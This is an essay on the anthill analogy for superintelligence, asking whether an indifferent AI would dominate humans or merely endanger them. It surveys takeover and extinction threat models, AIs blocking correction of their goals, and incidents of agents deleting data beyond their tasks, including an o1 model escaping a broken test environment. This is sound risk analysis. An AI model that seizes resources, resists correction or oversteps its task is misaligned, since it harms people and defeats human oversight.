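# The anthill analogy: whether a superintelligence indifferent to humans would dominate them or merely endanger them

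## The anthill image and the question it raises

Writers on artificial intelligence use the anthill analogy to explain how a very powerful AI could kill people without wishing them harm. When a crew builds a road over an anthill, the ants die, though nobody on the crew hates ants. These writers warn that an AI much stronger than humanity could likewise destroy people in the course of a project that has nothing to do with them.

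The comparison is easy to grasp as a warning about safety, but it also raises a question of political philosophy. Some powerful things rule over people, while others merely endanger them. A master and a flooding river can both ruin people's lives, but only the master's slaves need emancipation. An AI that related to humans as builders relate to ants would have more power than any master and be as indifferent to people as a river, so it is hard to say at first whether it would rule over them or merely endanger them.

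Most of these warnings concern a superintelligence. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and Sparrow (2023) uses the same wording in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. The definition covers only performance, not what such an intellect would want. (A US executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence". This usage is unrelated to Bostrom's and, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name*, leaves legal definitions unchanged for now.) We assume throughout that the superintelligence is an agent with goals, meaning that it ranks some outcomes above others and picks actions that bring the better ones about. Without that assumption, it could not dominate humans, since only an agent can be anyone's master.

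### From Wells to the road builders

The comparison is older than computers. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, the 1898 novel of a Martian invasion of England, an artilleryman who has seen the Martians crush the army tells the narrator, "This isn't a war." It never was one, he says, "any more than there's war between man and ants" (Book Two, chapter 7, Project Gutenberg text). Ants build cities and have wars and revolutions until men want them out of the way and remove them. This contains nearly all of the modern image, but the artilleryman adds, "We're eatable ants." The Martians feed on people, and he expects them to start catching humans systematically, pick the best, and keep them in cages to fatten and breed. He expects them to make pets of some and teach them tricks.

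His own plan is to live in the London drains, steal nothing, and clear out whenever the Martians come near, on the theory that they will not hunt creatures they regard as harmless vermin. So the speech holds two quite different futures. The people in the cages have owners. The people in the drains live near something dangerous and try to stay out from under its feet. (The narrator soon loses faith in the man, whose week of digging has produced a hole that the narrator could have dug in a day.)

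By the end of the 1990s, early writers on machine superintelligence were discussing a version of the idea without ants. On a mailing list in March 1999, Billy Brown doubted that a machine of vast power would concern itself with "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom (1999) asked why not, and argued that if the machine were better off with those atoms, "however slightly", everyone could be dead unless its makers had been wise enough to ensure that it was ethical.

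The best-known sentence of this kind comes from a chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* by Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports. A draft of the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, is dated 31 August 2006. Yudkowsky writes that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," but that your body consists of atoms it can use for something else. He is describing an AI with molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, which could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Such an AI would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic coercion. The rearrangement would kill people unless the AI specifically took its effect on them into account when choosing. In a later restatement, which the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted in order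 to answer it, Yudkowsky wrote that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost to an AI that wants only to make paperclips (Caplan 2016).

The anthill image became famous through the physicist Stephen Hawking, who used it while answering questions on Reddit in October 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the exchange, and the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* gives the same wording of the answer. Hawking wrote that you are probably not an ant-hater who steps on ants out of malice, but if you are in charge of a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". He concluded that humanity should not be put in the position of those ants, and asked the teacher who had sent the question to encourage students to think about how to make AI beneficial as well as how to create it.

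Elon Musk uses a road instead of a dam in his version of the analogy, which appears in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*. *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) reports that Musk promoted the film on Twitter on 6 April 2018. In the film, Musk says that if an AI has a goal and humanity happens to be in the way, it will destroy humanity "as a matter of course ...". He adds, "We don't hate ants, we're just building a road." Musk's AI does not think about its victims, whereas Hawking's engineer seems to know that the anthill is there and builds anyway.

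In the same film, Musk warns of an AI that becomes "an immortal dictator, from which we could never escape". Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* presents this and the anthill remark as a single thought, with the anthill as proof that the dictator would not have to be evil. This skips a step, because a road crew does not govern ants the way a dictator governs people. Musk seems to have moved between the two pictures before. An interviewer later reminded him that he had once said humans would be like an AI's house cats, and had only afterwards switched to anthills. Musk replied that the anthill was meant to show that AI need not hate people in order to destroy them, and called it "a risk not a prediction".

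By 2025 people were giving the warning without mentioning ants. It reached its largest recent audience through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president. The book was an instant bestseller in September 2025, and a member of Congress held it up in the chamber the following January, according to a first-anniversary post of the same title (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien 2026). In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that if anyone builds a superintelligence, the likeliest outcome is "literally everybody on the planet dying". He then explained, without appealing to hatred, why AIs act as though they want anything and why the things they are driven toward would be bad. By October 2026 the point that AI need not hate us was common enough for ChatGPT to make it when the science writer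 Julian Cribb asked how AI could make humans extinct. Its reply said in part that an AI "wouldn't necessarily need to hate humans or become conscious to be dangerous" (Cribb 2026, *How AI thinks it might end humans*).

### What the comparison claims

Hawking and Musk were both arguing against the belief that a dangerous AI must be malicious. Hawking was answering a teacher who kept having "The Terminator Conversation" with students. The press had led the students to think that people like Hawking and Musk believed in "evil AI", and the teacher wanted to tell them that the real trouble with software is that it behaves unpredictably in unusual cases and has no motives. Hawking agreed that the press had it wrong, but he named a different risk. He wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", because a superintelligent AI will be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people are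 in trouble if those goals differ from theirs. Musk begins his remark about the road, as Fox Business' *Elon Musk* prints it, by saying that AI "doesn't have to be evil to destroy humanity".

The anthill is a counterexample to the belief that an absence of malice by itself guarantees safety, because the builders bear the ants no grudge and the ants still die. But it does not show that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people, or that it would have projects that put people in its way. Those claims need separate arguments about what goals such a system would have and what it would do to achieve them.

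The comparison also combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that the strong party bears no ill will, that its power is so overwhelming that the weak can neither stop it nor bargain with it, and that the harm is a by-product of some other undertaking. The first two don't distinguish the builder from a master, since a master can be free of ill will and most masters in history have had overwhelming power over their slaves. If anything in the image does distinguish them, it is the idea that the harm is a by-product.

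The versions disagree on that point. Here, a side effect is a result of an action that is neither the goal nor a means to the goal, whether or not anyone foresaw it. The drowned ants in Hawking's valley are a side effect, because the dam would generate just as much power if no ants had ever lived there. The same is true of the ants in the way of Musk's road. In Yudkowsky's sentence, however, the AI takes human bodies apart for their atoms, so it has a use for those bodies and would be slightly worse off without them. Wells's Martians also have a use for people, and a much more specific one. Writers tend to treat the atoms and the anthill as interchangeable, and both do serve to deny malice. But whether the stronger party has a use for humans or only for the land they occupy may matter a good deal in deciding whether humans would be living under a master.

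### A kind master and a flood

Suppose a slave has a kind master who never beats her, gives her light work, and lets her go about the town as she pleases. Day to day, she may do more of what she wants than many free labourers can. But she needs his permission, which ends if his mood changes, and she has no court or contract to appeal to. Philosophers in the republican tradition, of whom Philip Pettit is the most influential today, call what is wrong with her position domination. They think one familiar view of freedom, that it means only that nobody is stopping you, misses this wrong because it counts her as free for as long as his good mood lasts.

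An agent dominates someone when it has the power to interfere in their choices at will, whether or not it ever uses that power. Interfering means removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option in someone's choice, or credibly threatening to do so. The agent can interfere "at will" when nothing forces it to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people understand their own interests. A master therefore dominates the people under him even if he never interferes with them. A law may constrain citizens without dominating them if they can contest and overturn it.

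A flood can ruin every plan of a village on a flood plain in one night, which is more than most masters do in a lifetime. Yet no one dominates the villagers. They cannot appeal to the river or offend it, and they have no reason to resent it. The river is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm that does not subject people to anyone's will. The villagers can protect themselves by building a levee or moving uphill.

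In Hawking's example, the ants drown in a flood, but the flood happens because an engineer in charge of a project decided to flood their valley. Does the engineer dominate the ants or merely endanger them?

If an indifferent superintelligence merely endangers people, they can object to it only to the extent that it is likely to hurt them, and they would have no objection to one that could be relied on to build elsewhere. If it dominates them, they can object even if it never harms anyone. Sparrow thinks that superintelligence in general would dominate people, and concludes that concern for human freedom is a strong reason to stop research that might produce it.

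The case for calling the road builder a master starts with the kind slave-owner. His slave is unfree because of what he could do to her, whether he is kind or merely bored. Sparrow argues this way about an AI that cares for people. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, had said in 1970 that humans might survive at the sufferance of computers, and that if lucky they might be kept as pets. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," Sparrow replies. He is writing about friendly AI, but his conclusion also applies to unfriendly and indifferent AI. He concludes that an AI dominates people so long as it has the power to interfere in their choices and can do so without reference to their interests. This describes the road builder better than the pet owner, because the pet owner gives some thought to the pet. It would also be strange if humanity could regain its freedom from a superintelligence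 just because the superintelligence lost interest in it.

The argument for calling the builder a hazard rather than a master starts from how masters use their power. A master gives orders, grants permission and punishes, and how the slave responds affects what happens to her next. The builder wants nothing from the ants. They can't please or provoke the crew, which would lay the same road in the same place if the nest were empty. Even Yudkowsky's AI has a use only for human atoms, not for human obedience, so it doesn't need blackmail or economic coercion, which are ways of getting people to do things. Sparrow treats pandering as a sign of domination and says people would work to please a superintelligence, much as dogs and cats work to please their owners. Trying to please an indifferent one would gain them nothing, and they would do better to keep out of its way, as the artilleryman plans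 to do by living in the drains.

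## What indifference means and how it can lead to human deaths

Hawking's engineer, who knows the ants are there, and Musk's road crew, which doesn't think about them, are indifferent in different ways. The word "indifferent" covers at least two other ways as well, and an AI could be indifferent in one of these ways without being indifferent in the rest.

The simplest form of indifference is zero weight, which means that your fate counts neither for nor against anything in an agent's goals. The chess program Stockfish, for example, picks moves that lead toward a win, regardless of whether its opponent enjoys the game. An agent that gives you zero weight can still treat you well. A farmer who values hens only for their eggs will still protect them from foxes, at least while they are laying.

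Inattention means an agent does not notice or represent those its actions affect. If the same farmer ploughs over a nest of field mice without learning it was there, she is inattentive, even if she is fond of mice. Disregard means the agent knows its action will affect others and gives this no weight. Hawking's engineer is a clear case of disregard if his survey map shows the anthill.

Finally, the strong may not need the weak party's work or goodwill to get what they want. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives the example of horses. Their numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and those that remain are there because some people enjoy having them. Those people don't need horses, but they still give them some weight.

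A builder who has never seen the nest isn't disregarding it, and if she likes ants, someone can save the nest by telling her about it. A superintelligence would be able to study humans, so it would already know in detail who lived in the valley and how long they could last without food or sunlight. But that knowledge would not make their survival one of its goals. It could use what it knew about them as an engineer uses what she knows about soil. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) makes the general point that a search for effective plans can serve any goal, so a very intelligent agent need not have humane motives.

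Musk's phrase "without even thinking about it" is therefore a poor description of a superintelligence. If such a system were indifferent to people, it would almost certainly know about them and not care, so telling it that people lived in the valley would not make it care.

### Why a goal harms what it leaves out

Giving human lives zero weight is not enough to cause deaths. Most of us give zero weight to the pebbles on a distant beach, and this doesn't affect them. An indifferent superintelligence would kill people only if pursuing its goal affected them.

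The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes this connection in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short comment for Edge.org. He writes that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that we may hate the result if we care about one of those variables. He compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

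A system can push a variable to an extreme without having any interest in it, because variables often compete for the same resource. Suppose there are 100 units of land. The AI uses x of them and humans have the rest, so h = 100 − x. If the AI's goal is to make x as large as possible, it will choose x = 100, which leaves h = 0. The goal has nothing to do with humans, and the AI would take all 100 units even if the land were empty. Humans are harmed only because the land it takes is no longer available to them. The AI never has enough land to stop early, because the hundredth unit is worth as much to it as the first.

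Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. In their model a person cares about L features of the world and gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. One of their examples is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they put only revenue and engagement quality into the goal, since diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The proof needs these assumptions:

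- The person always prefers more of every feature.
- The features compete. A limit on what is possible means that the robot eventually cannot raise one feature without lowering another.
- Each feature has a floor, a lowest value that it can take.
- The robot's goal always rewards more of the features it mentions, and the robot pursues that goal as far as the limits allow.

Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every feature omitted from the robot's goal ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise a feature in its goal. That would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

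As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, this may not be bad, since the floor could be comfortable. Their main theorem identifies when it must be bad. Roughly, the theorem requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states that are worth at least u to the person must be compact.) Then, for any level of welfare, however low, full optimisation takes the person down to that level or below it if at least one omitted feature has a low enough floor. The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient for this result. In the recommender example, the designers gain at first, but the gains level off and turn into losses whichever pair of features they put into the goal, so good early results are no evidence that the goal is safe.

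How much this tells us about a superintelligence depends on the assumptions. Pursuing a goal "as far as the limits allow" takes enormous power, which the AI in the anthill analogy is supposed to have. In the model, nobody can change the goal along the way. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell drop that assumption, the person can end up better off by revising the goal at regular intervals. This works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. If the robot could be as destructive as the model permits, the only guaranteed protection would be to switch it off at once. They also consider a robot that keeps every feature left out of its goal at its present value. Any progress on its goal then benefits the person, though they admit that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of features.

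The theorem also requires a goal for which more is always better, and not every goal is like that. If an AI needed only 30 units of land, people could keep the other 70 even if its goals gave them no weight. So whether an indifferent AI would kill everyone depends on how much its goals require as well as on what they leave out.

There are some reasons to doubt that people would really keep the 70 units. One comes from *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum about an AI that should produce exactly 15 widgets. Suppose that its score is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets it makes. Its expected score is then

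−(variance of w) − (average of w − 15)².

An ordinary factory can meet its production target on average, but strikes and breakdowns will still make its output vary. An AI running the factory can reduce that variation by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers and removing people who might interfere. Similarly, an AI that needed 30 units of land every year might fence off another 40 as insurance. This reasoning seems right but incomplete, because the benefit of extra insurance shrinks as the remaining risk shrinks, and taking people's land could provoke a fight that the AI would otherwise have avoided. A modest goal is therefore safer than a limitless one unless the AI is powerful enough to ignore such a fight.

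Yudkowsky gives other reasons in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training would leave an AI with many unplanned goals, and that the AI could probably always serve at least one of them a little better by using more energy. Even a lazy AI, he adds, might find that building an energetic one to do its work took the least effort.

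He cites a test of OpenAI's model o1 as evidence that AI companies are training for tenacity. The model had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but the software had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the software that printed the string. This is good evidence of persistence but weaker evidence of limitless wants, since retrieving the string completed the task.

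*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical counterpart to Hawking's remark that the real risk is competence, without modelling how resources are divided. It studies fixed goals that score only outcomes and ignore how the AI brings them about. A robot whose actions are random with respect to both the world and its designer's wishes will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that understands the world perfectly and pursues an arbitrary goal will rearrange the world into something its designer finds nearly worthless. The paper counts an outcome as catastrophic if its value to the designer falls below a threshold between these two levels. Under the paper's conditions, almost any such goal leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large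 amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

AI agents have already damaged things outside their tasks. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a Claude agent that was supposed to renumber some pages also deleted a year of lecture notes.

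Researchers have begun to build tests for this kind of harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines "collateral damage" as changes that an agent makes during ordinary work without the user's authorisation. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 tasks built from 47 templates, and an automatic checker records both whether the agent reached its goal and whether it caused collateral damage. An ordinary benchmark can specify just the desired end state, but the designers of a test for collateral damage also have to specify which objects the agent may edit, which fields it may change, whether it may notify anyone, and whether a related object in another tool is part of the request. In Russell's terms, they have to write down the variables that the goal left out. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent completes a harmless task but also deletes unrelated files, weakens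 access controls or corrupts data. The harm is easy to miss because the completed task reassures the user that the agent behaved correctly.

These examples support the claim that goals leave out things people care about, but they do not show an agent pushing those things to extremes because it benefits from doing so. Deleting the lecture notes did not help with the page numbers, so this case is more like the farmer and the field mice than the contest over land. A more careful agent would probably delete fewer syllabuses, whereas in the model of Marklund and colleagues, greater competence makes the outcome catastrophic.

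### Three routes to death

In the anthill picture, people die as a side effect. An AI that filled the Earth with factories could ruin the climate or boil the oceans with waste heat. It would gain nothing from the heat or the deaths, and if it could easily send the heat elsewhere, people could live without reducing its production. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the by-products of rapid industrial growth were a much more plausible danger to humans than the larger engineering projects Soares had in mind, though he thought other causes of death were even more likely.

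People could also die because the AI used resources that they need. Soares imagines an AI that surrounds the sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures its light, and leaves the Earth to freeze. The AI might also burn living things for fuel. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he has not done the calculation for years. He replies to the suggestion that the AI could mine asteroids instead by saying that it could do both. An indifferent AI would have reason to burn the biosphere as long as it contained more energy than it took to extract.

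On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". When an AI takes sunlight, people's deaths are strictly a side effect, because they do not help it collect the light. But the AI takes the light to achieve its goal, so it has to give up any sunlight that people keep. When an AI uses human bodies for their atoms, as in Yudkowsky's sentence, the bodies themselves are one of the resources it takes.

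The AI might also kill people because they could threaten it. Soares argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a serious rival to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to monitor them closely enough to prevent this. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that the AI would correctly recognise that people object to losing their resources, and would therefore treat them as a threat.

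An AI that removed people because of what they might do to its plans could still give their welfare zero weight. But it would need to pay close attention to them to work out who could build a rival, who was likely to resist, and what would stop them. Road crews don't kill ants to stop them from interfering. Removal therefore doesn't fit the anthill analogy, though writers often use it alongside the other two routes to reach the same conclusion.

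An AI also has the most reason to remove humans when it is not very far ahead of them. Christiano finds it plausible that a weak AI would kill most humans to win a conflict with them. He thinks the benefit to a very powerful AI would be negligible, because even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humans almost harmless for less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, this reason for killing people weakens as the gap in power approaches the gap between builders and ants.

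### Whether a little care would save people

People in this dispute largely agree that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in 2025 for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts this. The dispute is over whether AIs would really give human survival zero weight, and whether a very small positive weight would be enough for humans to survive.

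The land example shows why a small weight might or might not be enough. Suppose the AI now cares a little about how much land humans have, and give that concern a weight w. If it maximises ln x + w ln h, its best choice satisfies 1/x = w/h. Since x and h add up to 100, this gives

h = 100w / (1 + w).

With w = 0.01, people keep about 1 unit. They keep some land however small w is, because the logarithm makes each further unit worth less to the AI than the one before and makes leaving people with none infinitely bad.

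Now suppose that the AI maximises x + wh. Each unit it takes from people adds 1 to its score and subtracts w, so it takes everything if w is below 1. People get nothing whether w is 0.01 or 0.99, so even though this AI cares about humans, it acts exactly as an indifferent one would.

In a third possibility, which may be closer to what people hope for, the AI cares whether people survive but not how much land they have. Suppose people can survive on 1 unit of land, which is worth 1 to the AI in other uses, and their survival adds v to the AI's score. The AI will leave them the unit if v is greater than 1. The argument for extinction therefore allows the AI to place some value on human survival, as long as it places more on what it would have to give up.

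Sparing humans would take very little of an AI's resources. Christiano estimates that killing them would gain an AI somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thinks the largest loss from sparing them would be the delay from keeping the Earth habitable, which he guesses is closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt expects a delay of probably less than a month, which would lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach.

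Yudkowsky's figure is similar. The Earth blocks about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's light, so if the AI left a gap in the Dyson sphere for it, the AI would lose a little under half a billionth of the sunlight it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77, which he can easily afford but still won't send you.

The comparison with Arnault is meant to refute the claim that humanity would be safe simply because the solar system is large. It does, because the fact that something is easy to do is no reason to do it if you have no interest in doing it. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, and that this depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Christiano's argument is about whether a superintelligence would want to spare humanity, so the sunlight essay does not answer it.

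Christiano argued that there are many ways an AI could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made it. Preferences seem to form in messy ways, and he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence in complete indifference. Humans would happily spend a trillionth of their resources, about $100 a year for the whole species, on many things, such as helping aliens or treating fictional characters well. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. But he thought those deaths were less likely to come from the anthill scenario, in which an AI that cares nothing for people kills them incidentally for resources, than from war between AIs, violence by weak AIs during a takeover, or AIs with particular preferences that conflict with human survival.

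Soares replied that his post was only about what a truly indifferent AI would do. He granted that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he doubted that this would save existing humans. People who want to preserve nature might still change it a great deal, for instance to reduce the suffering of wild animals. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly replace us with a version it preferred, which Soares counts as the AI killing us.

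He and Yudkowsky develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that giving an AI some humanlike values is different from giving it all human values at a low weight. An AI might come to slightly prefer "free people getting what they want", decide that nearly all living things count equally as people, and then perhaps build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might also grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions. In the land example, the weight w would attach to something other than h, and the 1 unit that the AI set aside would go to the worms.

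This is a good reason not to treat a small amount of care as a guarantee. But it doesn't show that the care would miss its target almost every time, and they need that to conclude that human extinction is overwhelmingly more likely than survival. We can't tell how probable these failures are by counting the ways a preference could go wrong, since training might favour some preferences over others.

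Greenblatt estimates how likely misaligned AIs would be to spare humans after taking over, though he describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. He thinks it is about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because they cared slightly themselves or because other powerful beings, such as aliens, would reward them for it. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, because the AIs might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, be unable to stop racing one another, or never get around to such a minor priority. Together, these estimates give about a 70% chance that a small motivation would exist and be enough.

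After adjusting for the chance of stronger motivations and of slower industrial growth, Greenblatt puts the probability that industrial expansion kills everyone at about 15%. He adds about 5% for extinction caused by the takeover itself and 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people. Overall, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die on average. He thinks an AI that cared slightly about people would be little less likely to kill them during the takeover, when doing so could help it gain or keep power, so slight care mainly protects against the two routes that resemble the anthill.

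One reader of the notes accepted the structure of the argument but gave only a 10–15% chance that AIs would care about humans even a little. As an example of slight care, the reader described an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 1,000 points from using a star itself, and gains 10 points from letting humans use one. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing 8 million stars, so it would accept a fairly long delay to avoid killing them, but it would never give them a star.

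These probabilities are informed guesses about systems that nobody has observed. The guesses about the AI's motives matter far more than the estimates of how much it would give up by sparing people, on which the two sides nearly agree. That amount is small enough that even a tiny amount of well-directed care could outweigh it. Near-certainty that an AI would let everyone die, as ants die under a road, is therefore hard to justify, but so is confidence that it would care about people in the right way.

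Survival on these terms might also be very different from being left alone, since an AI that cared slightly about humans could boil the oceans and still keep everyone alive. Greenblatt points out that keeping people alive in a shelter would take an AI fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and that scanning their brains and running them as software would perhaps take fewer still.

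## Where the likeness between ants and humans fails

An AI that gave human survival no weight might still keep people alive if they were useful to it. Some people therefore hope that an advanced AI would trade with humans instead of killing them. A common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, took this reply literally in *We don't trade with ants* and asked why people don't.

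### Why nobody hires ants

Most of what ants could offer people is work. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack, or chase other insects off crops. People can't get much of this by force, since attacking a colony would gain them only its dirt and some tiny mouthfuls of food. The usual explanation for why people don't trade with ants is that ants have nothing people want, and that people could take it if ants did have something. Grace thinks this is broadly wrong because it treats trade as a swap of objects whose value is fixed.

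Grace then estimates the ants' wage. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, which would cost about $3 if they accepted sugar. She raises this to $5 in case they want more than subsistence. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), it moves about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that less than 50 grams of crumbs fall on a small cafeteria's floor each day. So ants could clean the floor for around $5 a day, while light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour in the United States. The figures are rough, but sweeping floors is one of the jobs at which ants have the least advantage.

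In Grace's view, people don't make this deal because they can't communicate with ants. Nobody can tell a colony what needs doing or that it will get something in return. Ants may also lack the concepts to understand an offer, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. But some trades would need very little communication. If people could tell the ants in a kitchen that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving at once, the ants would get the honey and people would be spared the trouble of killing them.

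An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle. It might have thoughts that no human could follow, but Grace replies that two parties can trade productively without sharing all of the cleverer one's concepts. For example, a simple offer to spare the ants if they moved elsewhere would achieve a lot.

Grace also considers the objection that being unable to communicate is just one way of being useless, so ants still show how the strong treat the useless. She partly agrees, but argues that a creature with no skills can still be worth dealing with if it understands a request to get out of the way. Ants are therefore probably more useless to people than an unskilled creature that could talk. She concludes that ants are useless to us only by "an accident of signaling systems", and that people might not become useless to AI so easily, even if AI took all power from them.

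She concedes that humans would be worse off than ants in one respect. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI systems will probably do everything people do eventually. But that may happen well after AI becomes very powerful, and people might still have several niche uses in the meantime.

### When trade protects the weaker side

Grace's argument shows that a weaker party can still be useful to a stronger one. Whether that usefulness would keep it alive depends on what else the stronger party could do with the resources the weaker one needs to survive.

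Suppose that people's work is worth L to an AI, which pays them p for it. The land, sunlight and materials they live on would be worth R to the AI if it took them, and taking them would cost it c. If the AI gives people zero weight and has to choose between trading with them and taking everything they have, it will trade only if

L − p > R − c.

Ants use almost no resources, only dirt and mouthfuls of food, which is why Grace can treat stealing from them as a poor substitute for trading with them. People use far more. They occupy land that could hold factories, and the AI Soares describes would burn the living world around them for fuel.

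Economists argue that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because the stronger party gains by concentrating on the work where its lead is greatest and buying the rest. This principle of comparative advantage is a reason to expect that L − p could stay above zero. But it rests on the assumption that each side keeps what it owns, so it can't be used to determine whether L − p would be larger than R − c.

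The balance would probably shift as the AI grew stronger, even if it remained just as indifferent to people. Suppose R is 10 throughout. For an early AI, human work might be worth 20 and cost 5, while a war to seize people's resources would cost 30, so the AI would gain 15 by trading and lose 20 by stealing. Later, machines can do the same work for 6, so human work is worth at most 6 to the AI. If people still need 5 to live and seizing their resources now costs only 1, the AI gains at most 1 by trading and 9 by stealing.

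The AI's total wealth doesn't appear in the inequality, so however rich it was, it would still take R if it gained more by doing so than by trading. The horses in Soares's example lost their jobs because cars made their work less valuable, even though their owners were growing richer.

Some work might keep its value because of who does it. People pay extra for a handwoven shawl even when a machine can make a similar one. An AI trained on human culture might similarly come to want things made by humans. But it would then not be indifferent to whether humans existed, and it might be satisfied with keeping a few thousand of them in something like a zoo.

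People could also try to bargain early, helping a weak AI in return for a share of the future. They would have to trust the AI to keep its promise once it could safely break it. Grace worries about whether an ant could keep a commitment, but the ants would have at least as much reason to worry about us. People already leave out sweet food for ants, and it is often poisoned, so a colony that understood an offer of honey would still need some way to tell a real offer from bait. Similarly, people would need to tell whether a much cleverer party meant what it promised, and if they could check an AI's intentions that well, they might have been able to build a safe one in the first place.

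Usefulness does not always lead to trade, either. Grace notes that people have used ants to control farm pests since about the year 400, and beekeepers make a living from bees without the bees' agreement. People house and protect bees because they are useful, but the bees are closer to the captives in Wells's cages than to business partners.

Communication also makes threats possible. Nobody can threaten an ant, because it wouldn't understand what would happen if it disobeyed. An AI could tell people to leave a valley or die, which is close to Grace's offer to the ants in the kitchen. It could also lie to them about their options. Both would count as interference as defined earlier. So although the ability to talk makes humans safer than ants in one way, it also gives an AI a master's tools, which the road builder lacks. (Whether a master has to use such tools is a separate question about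 domination.)

### Making the builder, and arguing with it

People will make the AI, or at least the systems that make it, and can try to give it goals that include human welfare, whereas ants had no part in making the people who build roads over them. This difference matters most because it bears on whether the AI would be indifferent at all. Hawking's advice not to put humanity in the position of the ants depends on people having a part in making the AI.

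The best reply is that an AI's makers often fail to give it a goal that captures what they want, as the designers in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example did, and that a powerful AI might stop them from correcting the mistake. People could therefore permanently lose their advantage over ants, perhaps before they noticed that the goal was wrong.

People may also influence an AI's goals without specifying them, whereas ants have no influence on a road builder's. Developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about what people value and why. This training might shape an AI's goals a great deal, which is a reason to doubt that they would resemble the arbitrary ones in the model of Marklund and colleagues.

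But an AI could learn what people value without valuing it. Human writing also includes many people who kill ants without thinking about it, so even an AI that adopted our attitudes might not care about weaker creatures. Training on human data makes an AI more likely to have some care for people, but it doesn't ensure that this care would be well directed.

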